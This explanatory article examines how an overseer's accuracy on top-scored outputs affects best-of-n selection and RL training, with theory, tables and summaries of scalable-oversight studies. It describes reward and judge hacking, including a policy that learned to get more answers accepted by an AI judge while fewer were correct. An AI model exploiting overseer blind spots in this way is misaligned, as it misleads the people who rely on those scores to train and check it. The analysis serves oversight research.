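# Overseer accuracy on the top-scored outputs and its value for training AI

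## How selecting on an overseer's scores changes which errors count

When an AI language model is trained, an overseer scores its outputs. The overseer can be a person, a person working with an AI assistant, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to give any output a number. Developers need overseers because much of what they want from a model, such as a sound summary or a useful research plan, has no answer key. Researchers test an overseer by comparing its scores with an expert score, the judgement of quality that a study treats as correct.

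An overseer's scores can be used to report how good an AI's outputs are. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents open scientific problems, uses an AI grading pipeline to estimate the quality of the agents' papers. To check the pipeline, the researchers gave scientists three anonymised AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and compared the scientists' judgements with the pipeline's. For reporting, the error on a typical paper is what matters. If the pipeline scores some papers too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel in the average, and if it scores every paper too high by the same amount, subtracting that amount corrects the scores.

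The other use of the scores is to choose outputs. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring output, or trains the model to produce more outputs like it, the overseer's mistakes no longer cancel out. Badly overrating an output makes it more likely to be chosen. If the overseer underrates a decent output, another decent one usually takes its place.

### Best-of-n selection and KL distance

The simplest way to choose outputs by score is best-of-n selection. The policy (the model that produces the outputs) writes n answers to one prompt, the overseer scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring answer. This leaves the model unchanged, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers.

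Researchers measure the strength of selection by KL distance, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each of many outputs drawn from the distribution after selection, they divide its new probability by its original probability and take the logarithm. The KL distance is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if selection hasn't changed the distribution, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

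For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n−1)/n. We can derive it by ranking all possible outputs by the overseer's score and writing u for an output's place in that ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The winner, the highest-scored of n samples, is at or below u only if all n samples are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives the formula.

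| n | KL distance (nats) | Chance that the winner is in the overseer's top tenth | Chance that it is in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% | 0.0015% |
| 256 | 4.55 | over 99.99% | effectively nil |

The last two columns follow from the same uⁿ, and they are the basic reason to suspect that errors at the top deserve special attention. With two samples, most winners come from outside the overseer's top tenth. With sixteen, randomly shuffling the bottom half of the overseer's ranking would almost never change which output wins.

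Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL distance, not the exact value, as earlier papers had assumed. It is nearly exact when each individual output is improbable, as with long texts. But for a model with just two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

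### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy writes outputs, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Most systems that learn from human feedback also charge the policy for drifting from where it began. They maximise

average score − β × KL distance from the starting policy,

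where β is the price of drift. Lambert gives the derivation of the ideal solution, which is short. Up to a constant, the objective equals minus β times the KL distance between the policy and a particular reweighted version of the starting policy. That distance is smallest, namely zero, when the two coincide. So in the ideal solution each output's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(score/β).

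The exponential gives high-scored outputs much more weight. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an output scored 0.9 gains a factor of about 2.7 over one scored 0.8, and about 148 over one scored 0.4. At β = 0.5, these factors are 1.2 and 2.7. Lowering β therefore has roughly the same effect as raising n in best-of-n selection. Real training runs only approximate this solution, and some omit the penalty. Without it, the number of training steps largely determines how far the policy moves.

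KL distance is useful for comparing weaker and stronger selection by the same method, but it is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning required far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the score, and some small, well-targeted changes alter behaviour a lot.

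Under the exponential formula, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves their probabilities unchanged, because every answer gains the same factor, which drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The winner in best-of-n does not change either. What the overseer knows about the prompt as a whole (for example, that it is hard and answers to it tend to be bad) therefore has no effect on which answer gains. It can affect which answers are selected when developers pool the answers to many prompts and fine-tune on the highest scores overall. In Lambert's worked example of that procedure, with five prompts and four answers each, one prompt supplies two of the five winners and another supplies none.

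### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In model training, this takes the form of overoptimization, where the overseer's score keeps rising under selection or training while the expert score stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may get equally high scores from the overseer on new examples, because the fault is in what the overseer rewards.

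Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, offers a compact case. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with a fixed AI judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion. The share of answers to unseen problems that the judge accepted went from 65% to 93%, while the share that were actually correct went from 61% to 44%. With the same training recipe but correctness itself as the reward, the policy reached 65%, so the fall is hard to blame on the recipe. (Some writers, Wang among them, keep the word "overoptimization" for runs where quality first improves and then declines. The broader sense includes runs like this one, where it hardly improves at all.)

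Such a result comes from false positives at the top, which are poor outputs that the overseer scores among the best. In one of Wang's examples, the policy has to find how many pictures three children drew. It correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The solution reads as fluently as a correct one, and a larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, gave it 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

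### What correlation and pairwise accuracy leave out

Studies usually summarise an overseer's agreement with experts using two figures. Overall correlation is the correlation between overseer and expert scores, pooled over all prompts and outputs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs that the overseer orders the same way as the expert; studies differ in whether they drop ties or count them as half right.

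Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives a small example of what the first figure can miss. A policy writes four answers to one prompt, with expert scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect overseer picks the first. An overseer that scores all four the same has to pick at random, for an expected expert score of 0.74.

If we add a harder prompt, with answers worth 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, an overseer could give 0.8 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one. Its correlation with the expert over the eight answers would be 0.96, but its choices would be no better than chance on either prompt because it scores all the answers to a prompt equally. Training on these tied scores would also leave the probability of each answer unchanged. In contrast, if the four answers to the easy prompt start out equally likely,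 training on accurate scores with β = 0.1 would raise the best answer's probability from 25% to 73% and the expected quality to 0.84. The within-prompt correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, would expose the problem.

Ties matter in practice because popular training algorithms rely on differences between scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wang used, samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often this happens.

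Pairwise accuracy has a different flaw because it doesn't measure whether the overseer ranks the best answer first. Suppose an overseer orders the same four answers correctly except that it swaps the top two. It gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%, but selection returns the answer worth 0.70, which is worse than picking at random would do on average. Another overseer puts the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order. It gets only three of the six pairs right, no better than guessing, but selection returns the best answer.

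Landesberg notes that global measures such as overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts, where prompt difficulty is one of the things to average over.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that an overseer's errors on top-scored outputs deserve more attention than its average agreement has a weaker and a stronger version, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

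The strong form of the claim is that an overseer is good enough for training if it orders the best outputs correctly, even if it misjudges the rest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It concludes from a mathematical model that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning as long as it ranks high-quality outputs accurately, and that overoptimization arises mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward outputs.

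The weak form of the claim is only that errors at the top matter more as selection strengthens. The same mathematical model also supports this. In it, an overseer that scrambles the ranking at the top can look acceptable at small KL distances, but the trained policy's win rate collapses as the distance grows.

The strong form, taken literally, cannot hold when selection is weak. With best-of-2, 81% of the selected outputs fall outside the overseer's top tenth, so how the overseer ranks ordinary outputs affects the result. These rankings also matter early in training, because a policy that seldom writes good answers must first learn from the differences between poor and middling ones. It learns little from an overseer that can't tell them apart.

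"The top" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the outputs that experts rate highest or those that the overseer rates highest. The second group matters for selection, because the selected outputs come from it. An overseer might rank every excellent answer correctly and still score one terrible answer above them all, and strong selection will find the terrible one. Keeping bad outputs out of the overseer's top therefore depends partly on how well it judges bad outputs.

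Even the weak form is an empirical claim about overseers. If an overseer's errors were of the same kind and size across all outputs, examining the top-scored ones closely might add little to what was already known from the correlation.

### Oversight experiments that grade free-form work

The distinction is relevant to scalable oversight, which is research on how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A common design in this research is the sandwiching experiment. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles: a non-expert who supervises, a model that can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants, and an expert who takes no part in the work and evaluates the result.

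Early experiments used questions with fixed answers. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and the instructions suggested asking it for the best arguments for and against each answer choice. Plain accuracy is a natural measure of success in that setting, because every wrong answer counts equally and nobody is searching for the wrong answer that a participant would find most convincing. Even so, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls accuracy a naive measure, partly because today's models are mostly truthful, so an arrangement that amounts to no oversight can score well.

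Free-form work has no fixed list of answers. Zhou and colleagues had non-experts, most of them simulated by a language model, guide an AI system in writing a requirements document for a website, and scored each document by the share of a list of requirements that it met. With GPT-5 writing the documents, their method raised the average score from 0.50 for ordinary chat to 0.67. They also used the non-experts' feedback as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training can then move the policy towards documents that the non-experts overrate, so their accuracy on those documents matters as well as their accuracy on typical ones.

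Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treat an oversight experiment as reward labelling. A weak AI judge decides whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem is correct, with or without a critic's arguments. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it reduced the judge's false positive rate (wrong solutions endorsed) by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false negative rate (correct solutions rejected) about the same. Elasky et al. consider reducing false positives more valuable for training, because a false positive teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward. They did not test this by training a policy on the labels.

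In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics against a weaker, fixed AI judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. The researchers could see the peak because mathematics problems have answers to check against. The open-ended work for which people want scalable oversight has no such check, so a developer watching the reward could not tell when to stop training.

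## Theory: when overall correlation predicts the gain from selection

A developer who cannot check every output can ask experts to rate a sample and compute the correlation between the overseer's scores and the experts' ratings. Under some conditions, that correlation predicts how much selection will help, however strong the selection is.

### The normal model

If the expert and overseer scores of the policy's answers to a single prompt follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ, the average expert score rises in a straight line with the overseer's score. If the expert scores have standard deviation σ, an answer scored z standard deviations above the overseer's average is expected to have an expert score ρσz above the expert average.

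Best-of-n selection returns the answer with the highest z, so its expected gain over a single random answer is

gain = ρ × σ × E[max of n standard normals].

The last factor, the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, depends only on n.

| n | Expected maximum | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.7 | Gain at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28σ | 0.39σ | 0.56σ |
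| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51σ | 0.72σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88σ | 1.24σ | 1.77σ |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41σ | 1.98σ | 2.83σ |

An overseer with correlation ρ therefore achieves a fraction ρ of a perfect overseer's gain at every n. Extra samples can also make up for a less accurate overseer. For example, best-of-16 with ρ = 0.7 gives a larger gain than best-of-4 with a perfect overseer.

The same formula applies outside language models. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) analyses a learner that repeatedly picks one of K random options, using an estimate of the rewarding direction in the space of options. The proof splits each option into the part along the estimated direction and an independent remainder. Picking the highest-scoring option raises the first part and does not change the remainder's average. The learner's gain is therefore the best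 possible gain times the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. This cosine plays the role of ρ.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on ρ too. For two random answers, the difference in expert score and the difference in overseer score are again jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the overseer orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The chance of that is

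pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

or about 75% for ρ = 0.7, 67% for ρ = 0.5 and 86% for ρ = 0.9. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived this relationship as an integral and evaluated it numerically; the integral equals the expression above.

This model is the best case for relying on correlation. In it, correlation and pairwise accuracy rank overseers in the same order, and examining the top-scored answers separately would add no information.

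The ρ in these formulas is the within-prompt correlation, so overall correlation can replace it only if the two are about equal. Suppose that half the variance in both sets of scores comes from differences between prompts, which the overseer judges perfectly. An overall correlation of 0.7 then corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of 0.4, and best-of-16 gains 0.71σ (with σ still the spread within a prompt). Using the overall correlation as ρ would give 1.24σ.

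Some experimental evidence supports the normal model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if expert scores are independent normal variables, no method of selection can gain more than σ√(2d) at KL distance d. The gain is at most d/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing this over t gives the bound. Best-of-16 with a perfect overseer reaches 92% of the bound. The paper also proves a second upper bound on the gain, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons available for training the overseer.

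To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the expert. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained overseers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The predicted curve fitted the gains from selection with an R² of 97% to 99%. They conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. However, the overseers learned from the same scores that later served as the standard, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where the labels themselves are misleading.

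### Regressional Goodhart

Even in the normal model, the overseer's score exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose the overseer's score is the expert score X plus independent noise Z. Some answers score highly because they are good and others because the noise happened to favour them, and selection picks up both. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. If X and Z are normal, the expected expert score of an answer with a given overseer score is

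expert average + (overseer's score − overseer's average) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end equals ρ², so with ρ = 0.7, about half (0.49) of any apparent advantage is real. In best-of-16, the winner's overseer score averages 2.52σ above the mean, and its expert score averages 1.24σ above.

The shortfall grows as selection strengthens, but the expert score keeps rising, because a fixed positive fraction of every increase in the overseer's score is real. Gao and colleagues also showed that the formula holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, if the noise stays within a narrow range. When they saw expert scores peak and then decline, they could infer that the noise broke these assumptions or that something else caused the decline. They mainly suspected what the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training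 data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The assumption that the average expert score never falls as the overseer's score rises is much weaker than normality, but it is enough to rule out a downturn. Raising n in best-of-n moves the winner up the overseer's ranking, so under this assumption it cannot make the winner worse on average. The same is true of the ideal solution in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A downturn under either method therefore means that, for at least some prompts, answers with higher overseer scores are worse on average over some range of scores. Heavy-tailed errors and false positives at the top can each make the relationship between overseer and expert scores nonlinear.

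Wen and colleagues tested whether real reward models fit the normal model. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the expert, with the others as overseers. Under best-of-n, some expert-overseer pairs were far from the normal model's predicted curve relating pairwise accuracy to overoptimization. The expert score hardly dropped as selection strengthened when one reward model was the expert, but it declined noticeably under nearly all the overseers when another was, even though the accuracies were similar. An overseer's accuracy was therefore not enough to predict whether stronger selection would do harm.

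### A local law for gentle selection

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gain without assuming normality. The formula applies to the ideal solution under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's probability under the starting policy by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). The gain in expert score is the covariance between the expert score and this factor over the starting policy's outputs.

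When β is large and selection is weak, the exponential factor rises almost linearly with the overseer's score. The gain then depends on the covariance between the overseer and expert scores, and hence on their correlation. As β shrinks, the factor becomes very large for a few top-scored outputs and close to zero for the rest, so the expert scores of those few determine the gain.

(On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the largest gain possible at each KL distance. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.)

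Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out what happens between the two extremes, starting from the weak end. For a small KL distance d, they proved that

gain ≈ A√d + Bd,

with an error that shrinks like d^(3/2). To define the coefficients, let J be an output's expert score minus the average expert score, and let Z be its overseer score in standard deviations from the overseer's average. Writing E for the average over the starting distribution,

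A = √2 × E[JZ] = √2 × ρσ,

B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) × E[JZ] × E[Z³].

A is proportional to the correlation. If A is negative, even the gentlest selection makes outputs worse.

B is the first correction to the correlation's prediction of how good the high-scored outputs are. Its first term, E[JZ²], gives most weight to outputs whose overseer scores are far from average. This term is negative if the expert score flattens out as the overseer's score rises, and positive if the expert score climbs faster and faster.

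The second term adjusts for skewed overseer scores. When the scores have a long upper tail, a given push towards high scores requires more KL distance, so a fixed distance allows a weaker push. With positive correlation, a long upper tail therefore lowers B, and a long lower tail raises it.

In the normal model B is zero, and the gain under ideal reweighting is exactly ρσ√(2d), a share ρ of the maximum that Aouad and colleagues derived. Two overseers that both have normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.7 show what B adds. For the first, the expert score follows the straight line 0.7σZ. For the second, it follows a curve that flattens, 0.7σZ − 0.1σ(Z² − 1), so B is −0.2σ. The two-term law is exact at every distance for this curve.

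| KL distance | Gain, straight line | Gain, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31σ | 0.29σ |
| 0.50 | 0.70σ | 0.60σ |
| 2.00 | 1.40σ | 1.00σ |
| 8.00 | 2.80σ | 1.20σ |

At a distance of 0.10 nats, the correlation predicts the gain from selection nearly correctly for both overseers. At 2 nats, it overstates the second overseer's gain by 40%. That overseer's gain peaks at about 6 nats and then declines.

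Real curves need not keep the same shape for so long. A negative B means only that the gain is starting to level off, and Choi and colleagues warn against reading it as a forecast of collapse. B also depends on the lowest-scored outputs, not just on errors at the top, because Z² is large at both ends of the overseer's scale. An overseer whose lowest-scored outputs are exceptionally bad can have a negative B even if it ranks good outputs well.

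### Tests on summaries, translations and stories

Choi and colleagues tested the law on collections of machine-written texts that several people had rated. In most tests, one rater was the overseer and the average of the other raters was the expert score. In another, GPT-4o was the overseer and scored summaries that people had also rated. To simulate selection, they gave more weight to the texts with higher overseer scores and recalculated the average expert score. They trained no model and generated no text for these tests. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and forecast the gain on the other 70%, repeating this for 50 random splits.

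The table shows average results at d = 0.10. The gains are in each dataset's own units, so only the percentages, which give the error as a share of the actual gain, can be compared across rows.

| Overseer and texts | Actual gain | Error using A alone | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater, summaries | 0.2147 | 0.0310 (14%) | 0.0174 (8%) |
| Human rater, translations | 0.8524 | 0.1298 (15%) | 0.0846 (10%) |
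| Human rater, stories | 0.3327 | 0.0162 (5%) | 0.0148 (4%) |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.0680 | 0.0165 (24%) | 0.0118 (17%) |

Correlation alone predicts the gain well here. With human raters as overseers, the forecast based on it is off by 5% to 15% of the gain. Agreement among the human raters predicted the gain much less well. For the GPT-4o judge, a forecast based only on how widely the two sets of scores varied had an error of 0.1508, more than twice the gain.

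Adding B helped most on summaries and least on stories, where the improvement over the whole range of distances was too small to distinguish from chance. Calculated directly from the ratings, B was negative in all 32 combinations of rater and quality measure for summaries and all 61 for translations, but in only 2 of 15 for stories. Levelling off is therefore common, but an overseer's correlation doesn't show whether it will happen. Choi and colleagues used simulations to test whether coarse rating scales alone could produce the negative values. Coarse scales made a negative B only slightly more common, which falls far short of explaining the results for summaries and translations.

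B is harder to estimate than A. Depending on the dataset, between 25% and 53% of the individual estimates had margins of error that included zero. Including B also helps only when the ratings are fairly clean. Adding random noise to the ratings eliminated the advantage at one standard deviation for expert raters and half a standard deviation for crowd workers.

These forecasts also pool texts written from different sources, so some of the gain from giving more weight to high-scored texts may come from favouring easy sources over hard ones. Best-of-n and training on a fixed set of prompts cannot gain in this way, so the close match in the table is weaker evidence about choosing among answers to the same prompt.

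### How gentle the tested range is

The main tests stop at a KL distance of d = 0.10. Best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n selection, already has a distance of 0.19, and the distance for best-of-16 is about eighteen times the limit. Choi and colleagues calculated the KL distance of best-of-n on their own data for eleven values of n from 2 to 64. Only four of the 2,101 cases fell within the tested range. All four were best-of-2 on summaries where at least 85% of the texts shared the top score, so selection could hardly change anything.

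In an additional test that extended the range to 0.20 for summaries, the two-term forecast was still more accurate. With the GPT-4o judge, the forecast's error at that distance was 0.0165, compared with 0.0277 for A alone. This result doesn't extend the law to best-of-2, because best-of-n weights outputs by their rank, while the law assumes weights that depend exponentially on the scores themselves.

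They also tested the law on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. One reward model chose the pairs, and a second stood in for the expert. At an average KL distance of 0.04, the expert score rose by 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have given. The two-term forecast had an average error of 0.017 and the A-only forecast 0.019. Neither was much better than predicting no gain, which would have given an error of 0.021. Part of the two-term forecast's small advantage was luck, because a negative B lowered the prediction and happened to offset the optimiser's failure to reach the ideal gain.

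A forecast can be accurate in this range even if the overseer is bad at identifying the best outputs. On a typical quality measure, only 15% of the summaries in GPT-4o's top tenth were also in the human raters' top tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. The law still predicted the gain at d = 0.10 reasonably well, because gentle selection shifts weight across the whole range of scores.

Strong selection picks outputs from the very top of the overseer's ranking, where a modest sample of ratings has little data. Choi and colleagues give the example of a developer with 300 rated outputs. In best-of-256, half of the winners come from the top 0.27% of the ranking, and a random sample of 300 outputs contains, on average, fewer than one output from that group. A correlation computed from those 300 can predict the gain from best-of-256 only if the pattern among ordinary outputs also holds at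 the top.

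## Theory: when errors at the top decide the result

Strengthening selection changes which outputs the overseer needs to score accurately. Under the ideal solution with a KL penalty, raising 1/β strengthens selection. The average expert score then changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between the expert and overseer scores over the outputs the policy produces at the current strength of selection. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a version of this rule in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to find the point where the covariance reaches zero and further selection stops helping.

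At the start, the rule matches the local law for gentle selection, because the policy still produces its ordinary outputs. Later, the policy mostly produces outputs that the overseer scores highly. If expert and overseer scores are negatively correlated among those outputs, more selection makes the policy's outputs worse, whatever the correlation was at the start.

### A formula for the cost of an error

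How much an error matters depends on where in the ranking it falls. A theorem in *Chasing the Tail* by Zhang and colleagues makes this exact under two assumptions. The first is that the expert scores of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's expert score is also its place in the expert's ranking. The second is that a fixed map f turns each expert score into an overseer score. The map can shuffle the ranking, but the overseer's scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

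The proof groups the answers by their overseer score u. Each group has the weight exp(u/β), and its expert score is f⁻¹(u), the score that f maps to u. The average expert score after training is therefore

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du ÷ ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du.

The KL distance depends only on the distribution of the overseer's scores, which is the same for every f. At a given β, an accurate overseer and a very inaccurate one therefore move the policy equally far, so comparing them with the formula is fair.

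At β = 0.1 the KL distance is 1.3 nats, about the same as for best-of-9. The top-scored tenth of the outputs then has 63% of the weight, and the bottom half has 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the formula for overseers that reverse part of the ranking. Reversing the top does harm at larger KL distances. When the bottom was reversed instead, an overseer that ranked only the best 10% of outputs correctly still approached the optimum at moderate distances, and one that ranked the best 40% correctly was close to it at all the distances plotted. The table gives values of the integral for these cases. For comparison, a random output has an average expert score of 0.50.

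| Overseer's error | Rank correlation with expert | β = 0.5 (0.15 nats) | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.02 (2.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 0.998 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Worst 60% in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Worst 90% in reverse order | −0.46 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The overseer in the last row has a negative correlation with the expert and orders only 19% of pairs correctly, but under strong selection it does almost as well as a perfect overseer. Under gentle selection it does worse than chance, and at 1.3 nats it is still far behind the perfect overseer. Getting the top tenth right is therefore enough only when selection gives the other nine tenths almost no weight.

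Reversing the order of the top outputs does limited harm. If the overseer ranks the best share c of the outputs in reverse, the output it scores highest has an expert score of 1 − c, and the average expert score approaches that value as β approaches zero. With the best tenth reversed, the average peaks at about 0.93 and then falls to 0.90. The average collapses only when the reversed share is much larger. With the best half reversed, it peaks at about 0.63 and then falls to 0.50, the average for random outputs.

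### Misordered good outputs and false positives

An overseer can also be wrong at the top in a different way, by giving its highest scores to bad outputs. Suppose it ranks the worst 1% of outputs above everything else and orders the other 99% perfectly. Its rank correlation with the expert is 0.94 and its pairwise accuracy is 98%. At β = 0.1, the average expert score is about 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the overseer that reverses the whole best tenth. At β = 0.02, the average is 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the overseer with a correlation of −0.46.

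In best-of-n, a bad output wins whenever at least one appears among the n samples, and its expert score is at most 0.01. The chance that none appears is 0.99ⁿ. The winner is then the best of n good outputs, with an average expert score of 0.01 + 0.99 × n/(n+1). For n = 64, the chance of avoiding bad outputs is 0.526 and the winner then scores 0.985 on average, so the overall average is about 0.52.

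| n | Chance of no bad sample (0.99ⁿ) | Perfect overseer | Best 10% reversed | Worst 1% on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 91% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 8% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The last column peaks at n = 9 and, from n = 69 onward, is worse than choosing at random. More generally, if a small share p of outputs are false positives of this kind, quality peaks at around 1/√p samples and falls back to that of a random output at around 0.7/p samples. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% moves the peak from best-of-9 to about best-of-100.

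This example is a problem for the strong form of the claim about top-scored outputs, because the overseer in the last column ranks the best 99% correctly and still fails. In the curves with a reversed bottom, the badly ordered outputs stay at the bottom, so the overseer's top tenth is always the expert's top tenth. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion requires bad outputs to stay at the bottom, so the overseer must recognise them as bad, even if it can't tell which is worst.

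How far the overseer overrates a bad output also matters, but only for some methods. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and average acceptability is 0.743. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the hack and acceptability falls to 0.4. But the hack's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good output's, so training at β = 0.1 raises acceptability to 0.82. The policy becomes worse than it was at the start only when β falls below about 0.008. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap, and becomes worse than random choice at n = 19.

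A similar effect limits how many times it is useful to resample a computer program until one passes a check, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with an imperfect checker, using the rates observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on the programming tasks in HumanEval. In this model, the expected value peaked at three samples or fewer, even with free computation.

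One response is to choose less greedily. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and constructed an expert score that matched a reward model's score except among the top-scored answers, where it fell as the reward model's score rose. They compared best-of-n with a softer version that picks one of the n answers at random, favouring those the reward model scored higher. With the disagreement confined to the top 5%, a well-tuned softer version raised the average expert score by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. Tuning it requires expert scores for a sample of answers that includes enough top-scored ones to show the decline.

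They also state a theorem that for best-of-n and any bounded expert score, average quality either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or turns only once. That would make such tuning easy, but it is false for some expert scores. Suppose outputs that the overseer ranks between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Average quality is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.91 at n = 9, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it turns twice. Quality is guaranteed to turn at most once only if the expert score turns at most once along the overseer's ranking. Otherwise, a developer who finds one peak may have missed a higher one.

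### When good outputs differ widely in value

Misordering good outputs does little harm in these examples, partly because expert scores are assumed to be evenly spread, so the best output scores only slightly higher than one at the 90th percentile. Zhang and colleagues defend assuming an even spread by pointing out that the average score then equals the win rate, the chance of beating an output from the starting policy. The assumption is reasonable for modeling win rates, but a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning output is.

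Suppose instead that expert scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that a few outputs are worth several times as much as a typical good one. With a perfect overseer, best-of-256 returns an output worth 6.1 on average. If the overseer ranks the best tenth of outputs in reverse order, it returns one worth 2.3. With evenly spread scores, the two overseers would return outputs worth 1.00 and 0.90. Telling excellent outputs from good ones could therefore matter a great deal for work such as research proposals, where one excellent idea may be worth more than many decent ones.

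Requiring the overseer's scores to be evenly spread is harmless for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The requirement restricts training with a KL penalty, because the exponential weights depend on the gaps between scores. If an overseer gives its top score to a fifth of the outputs, training cannot concentrate the policy any further within that fifth.

### Heavy-tailed errors

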